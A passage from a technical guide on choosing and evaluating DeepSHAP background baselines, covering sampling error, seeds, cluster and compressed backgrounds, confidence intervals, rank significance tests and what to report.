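$$C_m\approx\frac{m}{100}\,C_{100}.$$

A three-minute pilot therefore predicts half an hour for 1,000 baselines.

Someone who only wants an overall feature ranking can save time by explaining fewer inputs. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of explained patients from 8,982 to 1,579, and DeepSHAP's running time fell from 17.07 to 3.72 minutes. In the original running time, they could then use about 4.6 times as many baselines, which would more than halve the standard error.

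*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used 40 baselines both to limit computation and to avoid out-of-distribution artifacts. A small random background doesn't help avoid these artifacts, because on average it contains the same share of unusual records as a large one.

Using the whole training set as the background eliminates variation from background sampling. Hwang and colleagues still found different top-three features in about 9% to 13% of comparisons on German Credit with the full training set, but they used KernelSHAP, which sampled coalitions.

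### Fixed seeds

A fixed random seed makes a script draw the same baselines on every run. This makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. In the example network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$, 10.5% of random backgrounds with 10 baselines rank $x_2$ first, although $x_1$ has the larger average attribution. A seed that produces one of these backgrounds gives the wrong order on every run.

An analyst can also easily try several seeds and report only the one that gives the preferred answer. With 20 seeds, there is an 89% chance that at least one puts $x_2$ first. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) warn about choosing seeds this way, which they call "random seed/state hacking".

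Using one background for several inputs makes comparisons between them more precise. In a linear model, the difference between two patients' attributions is $\beta_i(x_i-x_i')$ whatever the shared baselines are, so the sampling error cancels completely. With separate backgrounds, the errors of both explanations would remain in the difference. In a nonlinear network, sharing a background cancels only part of the error.

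### Cluster centers

Another approach is to choose baselines that represent the data better than a random draw of the same size. K-means clustering divides the training records into groups, and the average of each group then serves as a baseline. The shap package includes a function for this.

Hwang and colleagues tested cluster centers with KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP, but not with DeepSHAP. The explanations hardly changed between runs, but they were often far from those based on the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features with 100 cluster centers differed from those with the full training set in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for 100 random records.

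This happens because averages are less spread out than the records they replace, and a nonlinear model's attributions depend on that spread. K-means can divide the four baselines of the example network into two clusters in two equally good ways. DeepSHAP gives attributions of 1 and 0.5 with one clustering and 0.8 and 0.45 with the other, instead of 0.833 and 0.417. Repeating the calculation with the same clusters would not reveal the error.

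Clusters of unequal size cause a further problem for DeepSHAP. KernelSHAP can weight each center by the number of records it represents, but DeepExplainer takes an array of baselines and gives them equal weight. A cluster of ten patients would count as much as one of 5,000 unless the user computes the attributions for each baseline separately and weights them by cluster size.

### Balanced classes

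Liu and colleagues, who included Yuan, did use DeepSHAP, on the same hospital data as Yuan's study. Only 8.8% of the patients died, so a random background consists mostly of survivors. The researchers raised the share of deaths to 50%, first in the background and then among the patients whose predictions were explained as well.

They judged the result in two ways, first by looking at plots of the attributions. They marked 14 points that did not follow the general trend, such as an older patient whose age seemed to lower the risk. Balancing the background removed 11 of these points, and balancing the explained patients removed two more. They believe the last one, a patient with very high chloride, is a real outlier.

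They also trained new networks on only the top-ranked features and measured each network's AUC, the probability that it predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random survivor. Networks trained on the top three features had an AUC of 0.747 with the balanced ranking and 0.733 with the original. With the top five features, the AUCs were 0.775 and 0.772, and with the top nine they were the same.

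This is weak evidence that balancing makes explanations more reliable. The gain of 0.014 is about as large as the uncertainty in the AUC of their full network, which was 0.827 (95% interval 0.814 to 0.841). They also didn't redraw the backgrounds, so we can't tell whether another ordinary random sample would have removed some of the odd points too.

Like any deliberate choice of background, balancing also changes the average that a prediction is compared with. If the average prediction is 14% on a random background and 35% on a balanced one, the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 20% add up to +6 percentage points with the random background and −15 with the balanced one. A doctor who wants to know why this patient's risk is above average needs the random background.

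Stratified sampling can reduce the variation without changing what the attributions measure. A random background of 100 patients usually contains between 3 and 14 deaths, and this number affects every attribution. Drawing exactly 9 deaths and 91 survivors each time removes the variation caused by the number of deaths. Hwang and colleagues tried a similar method, drawing 20 records from each fifth of the training data, ordered by predicted probability, but the feature rankings remained unstable. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed in 10% to 65% of comparisons across random, stratified and compressed backgrounds, depending on the model.

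### Compressed backgrounds

Baniecki and colleagues call their method "compress then explain". It selects a small set of real records whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full dataset, then uses them as the background. The selection algorithm, kernel thinning, repeatedly goes through the records in pairs and keeps one of each pair, so that the records it keeps and those it drops stay similar overall. It measures similarity by the maximum mean discrepancy,

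$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)=\sup_{\|h\|\le 1}\bigl|E_p[h]-E_q[h]\bigr|,$$

which is the largest difference between the averages of any sufficiently smooth function $h$ on the two sets. A coalition's payoff is an average over baselines, so if the network is smooth, a background with a small discrepancy gives nearly the same payoffs as the full data.

The researchers tested the method on five tabular datasets with trained neural networks, repeating each experiment 33 times. They measured error against an explanation that used the full validation set or, for large datasets, a part of it 20 times the size of the compressed background. On four of the datasets, compression reduced KernelSHAP's average error by 38% to 40% compared with random backgrounds of the same size. The errors also varied about half as much between repeats. Selecting 128 records out of 20,000 took less than a second.

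They did not test DeepSHAP. The most similar method they tested was expected gradients, which also makes backward passes through a network and averages over baselines. Compression reduced its error by 35% on handwritten digits, 40% on pictures of clothing and 21% on CIFAR-10. Achieving a 40% reduction with random baselines would take about 2.8 times as many of them. Compression will probably help DeepSHAP too, as long as its single-baseline attributions change smoothly from one baseline to the next.

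The benefit for rankings is less certain. Hwang and colleagues used KernelSHAP on an FT-Transformer to compare random and compressed backgrounds of 100 records. The table gives the share of comparisons in which two runs had different leading features.

| Dataset | Random | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% |

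Compressing the background helped on the largest of the three datasets but not on the two small ones. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features also differed from those found with the full training set more often with compressed backgrounds (16%) than with random ones (6%). Compression is worth trying when each backward pass takes a lot of compute. Otherwise, a larger random background is simpler and makes the remaining error easier to calculate.

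### A standard error from one run

DeepSHAP calculates $m$ single-baseline attributions for each feature and normally returns only their average. Keeping all of them gives a standard error with no additional passes through the network.

Captum's DeepLiftShap averages the attributions over baselines itself, but the plain DeepLift class accepts one baseline per input, according to Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix*. A user can therefore copy the explained input $m$ times, pair each copy with a different baseline and run DeepLift on the whole batch to get one row of attributions per baseline.

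For each feature, the average over the rows is DeepSHAP's attribution and the standard deviation is an estimate of $s_i$. A 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\phi_i\pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m}.$$

Merrick and Taly proposed this interval in 2019 as part of a method for contrastive explanations, in which the user chooses a group to compare the input with and samples baselines from it. In their bicycle example, the interval for the hour of the day was −36 to 15 rentals with 100 baselines and 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

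The interval estimates DeepSHAP's average over all possible baselines, not the exact Shapley value. In the example network, a typical interval for $x_1$ with 10,000 baselines runs from 0.816 to 0.850, which excludes the exact value of 0.875.

The formula also assumes that the baselines are a random sample, so it doesn't apply to cluster centers or compressed backgrounds, whose records depend on one another. For compressed backgrounds, users can repeat the selection with several seeds and measure the spread. This doesn't work for cluster centers, because the explanations they produce can be nearly the same from run to run and still be wrong.

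Rare baselines can make the interval too narrow. Suppose a feature has an attribution of 1 against 1% of the training records and 0 against the rest. About 37% of random backgrounds of 100 records contain none of that 1%, and for those backgrounds the estimate is 0 and the interval has zero width.

The single-baseline attributions also show when an average is misleading. When Merrick and Taly explained an income model's low prediction for a well-educated person, education had an average attribution of only −0.01. After they clustered these attributions, education averaged +0.08 in a group containing 28% of the baselines, −0.15 in one with 10% and −0.47 in one with 2%. They recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on the average.

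### Choosing the background size from a margin

The formula for the interval can be turned around to find the background size. For a margin of error $\varepsilon$, and with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the number of baselines is

$$m=\left(\frac{z\,s_i}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

If $s_i=0.5$ and the target margin is 0.05, this gives $(1.96\times 0.5/0.05)^2=384.2$, so 385 baselines are enough. Halving the margin to 0.025 takes 1,537 baselines. With the 100 and 1,000 baselines that SHAP recommends, the margins would be 0.098 and 0.031. Whether these margins are small enough depends on the size of the attributions.

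If the training set is small, drawing baselines without replacement reduces the number needed. If a very large dataset would require $m$ baselines, a training set of $n$ records requires $mn/(m+n-1)$. With 790 records, as in German Credit, 259 baselines give the same margin as 385 from a very large dataset.

The user can measure the compute required and estimate $s_i$ from the pilot run of 100 baselines. $s_i$ varies between features and between explained inputs, so it is safer to use the largest value among the features that matter. Because the pilot only estimates $s_i$, the user should recalculate the interval after the full run.

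### Testing whether two ranks differ

To test whether feature 1 really ranks above feature 2, the user can subtract their attributions baseline by baseline, giving $d_j=a_1^{(j)}-a_2^{(j)}$. The interval for the average difference is

$$\bar d\pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt m},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If it excludes zero, the data support the order. Pairing matters because both features use the same baselines, so their errors are related.

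Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for computing an interval for the difference. With 30 baselines in the example network, typical intervals are 0.52 to 1.14 for $x_1$ and 0.26 to 0.57 for $x_2$. These overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.81, which excludes zero. This won't happen in every sample, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 54 baselines.

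Feature rankings use absolute values. If feature 1 has a positive attribution, it ranks above feature 2 only if both $\phi_1-\phi_2$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2$ are positive, so the intervals for both need to be above zero.

For a ranking over many explained inputs, bootstrapping the baselines is easier. The user resamples the stored rows with replacement, using the same resampled baselines for every input, and recalculates the ranking each time without running the network again. For the 13,476 hospital patients, 21 features and 100 baselines, the stored attributions would take about 113 megabytes. The bootstrap still inflates the importance of weak features, because each ranking uses absolute values of noisy averages.

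Testing all 210 pairs of 21 features at the 5% level would produce about ten false positives if the features were equally important. A simple and cautious rule for the leading feature is to divide the error rate by the number of other features it is compared with. With 20 comparisons and a total error rate of 5%, its lead over each of the other features must be at least 2.8 standard errors.

The rank test of Goldwasser and Hooker has a less strict threshold. It works down from the top feature and stops at the first failure. Every rank before that point is correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They also offer a test of whether the top $K$ features are the right set, in any order, which is often more relevant for an explanation that lists three reasons. Both tests assume the scores are unbiased as well as independent, so DeepSHAP users may prefer the stricter rule with paired differences.

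Adding baselines until a test gives a significant result is also a mistake. If two features have equal attributions and the user tests them at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of finding a false difference rises to about 14%. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this with a sequential test, which divides the likelihood of the data if the observed order is right by their likelihood if it is wrong. The test accepts the order only when this ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed rate of false claims and $\beta$ the rate of missed differences. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the ratio must reach 8. A simpler solution is to choose $m$ in advance.

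None of these tests can detect a wrong order caused by approximation error, and more baselines only make such an order look more certain.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a DeepSHAP explanation:

- the records from which the baselines came, the method of selecting them, and the reason for comparing the input with that group
- the background size and the random seed, or preferably a list of the baselines
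- the output that DeepSHAP explained (a probability or a score) and its average on the background
- a confidence interval for each attribution
- the features whose order the data can't settle, shown as ties
- a comparison with exact or unbiased Shapley estimates for a few inputs

Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting several complete runs instead of one. Their sample report lists each feature's median attribution, its range, its highest and lowest rank, and how often it reached the top three. For the German Credit applicant whose reasons kept changing, savings status had a median attribution of 0.055, ranked between first and fourth, and reached the top three in three of five runs. This format is easier for a non-specialist to read than a standard error. Ten runs with 100 baselines take about as much computation as one run with 1,000, and averaging the ten gives nearly the same precision.

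The comparison with Shapley values is the only item on the list that measures the approximation error. It should use the same baselines as DeepSHAP, so that the measured error doesn't include sampling variation. Full enumeration is feasible for up to about 20 features with a small network and a modest background. According to a paper quoted by Baniecki and colleagues, shap's ExactExplainer randomly selects 100 records from any background larger than that, so users should check the background size.

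With more features, an estimator that samples orders is the practical choice. Chen and colleagues list several in their survey, including IME. SHAP provides a version of IME called SamplingExplainer, which its documentation recommends for large backgrounds. For 21 features, following one random order against one baseline takes 22 runs of the network. Using 100 orders for each of 100 baselines therefore takes 220,000 runs per explained input, about a thousandth of the number needed for full enumeration. If a feature's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1 between orders, the standard error of their mean is 0.001, small enough to detect an approximation error of 0.01.

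About twenty randomly chosen inputs would give a rough idea of the typical error, and any others whose explanations will affect a real decision are worth adding. If the top-ranked feature in DeepSHAP's explanation differs from the reference for several of these inputs, a larger background won't fix the problem. The sampled Shapley values are then the better explanation for those decisions.
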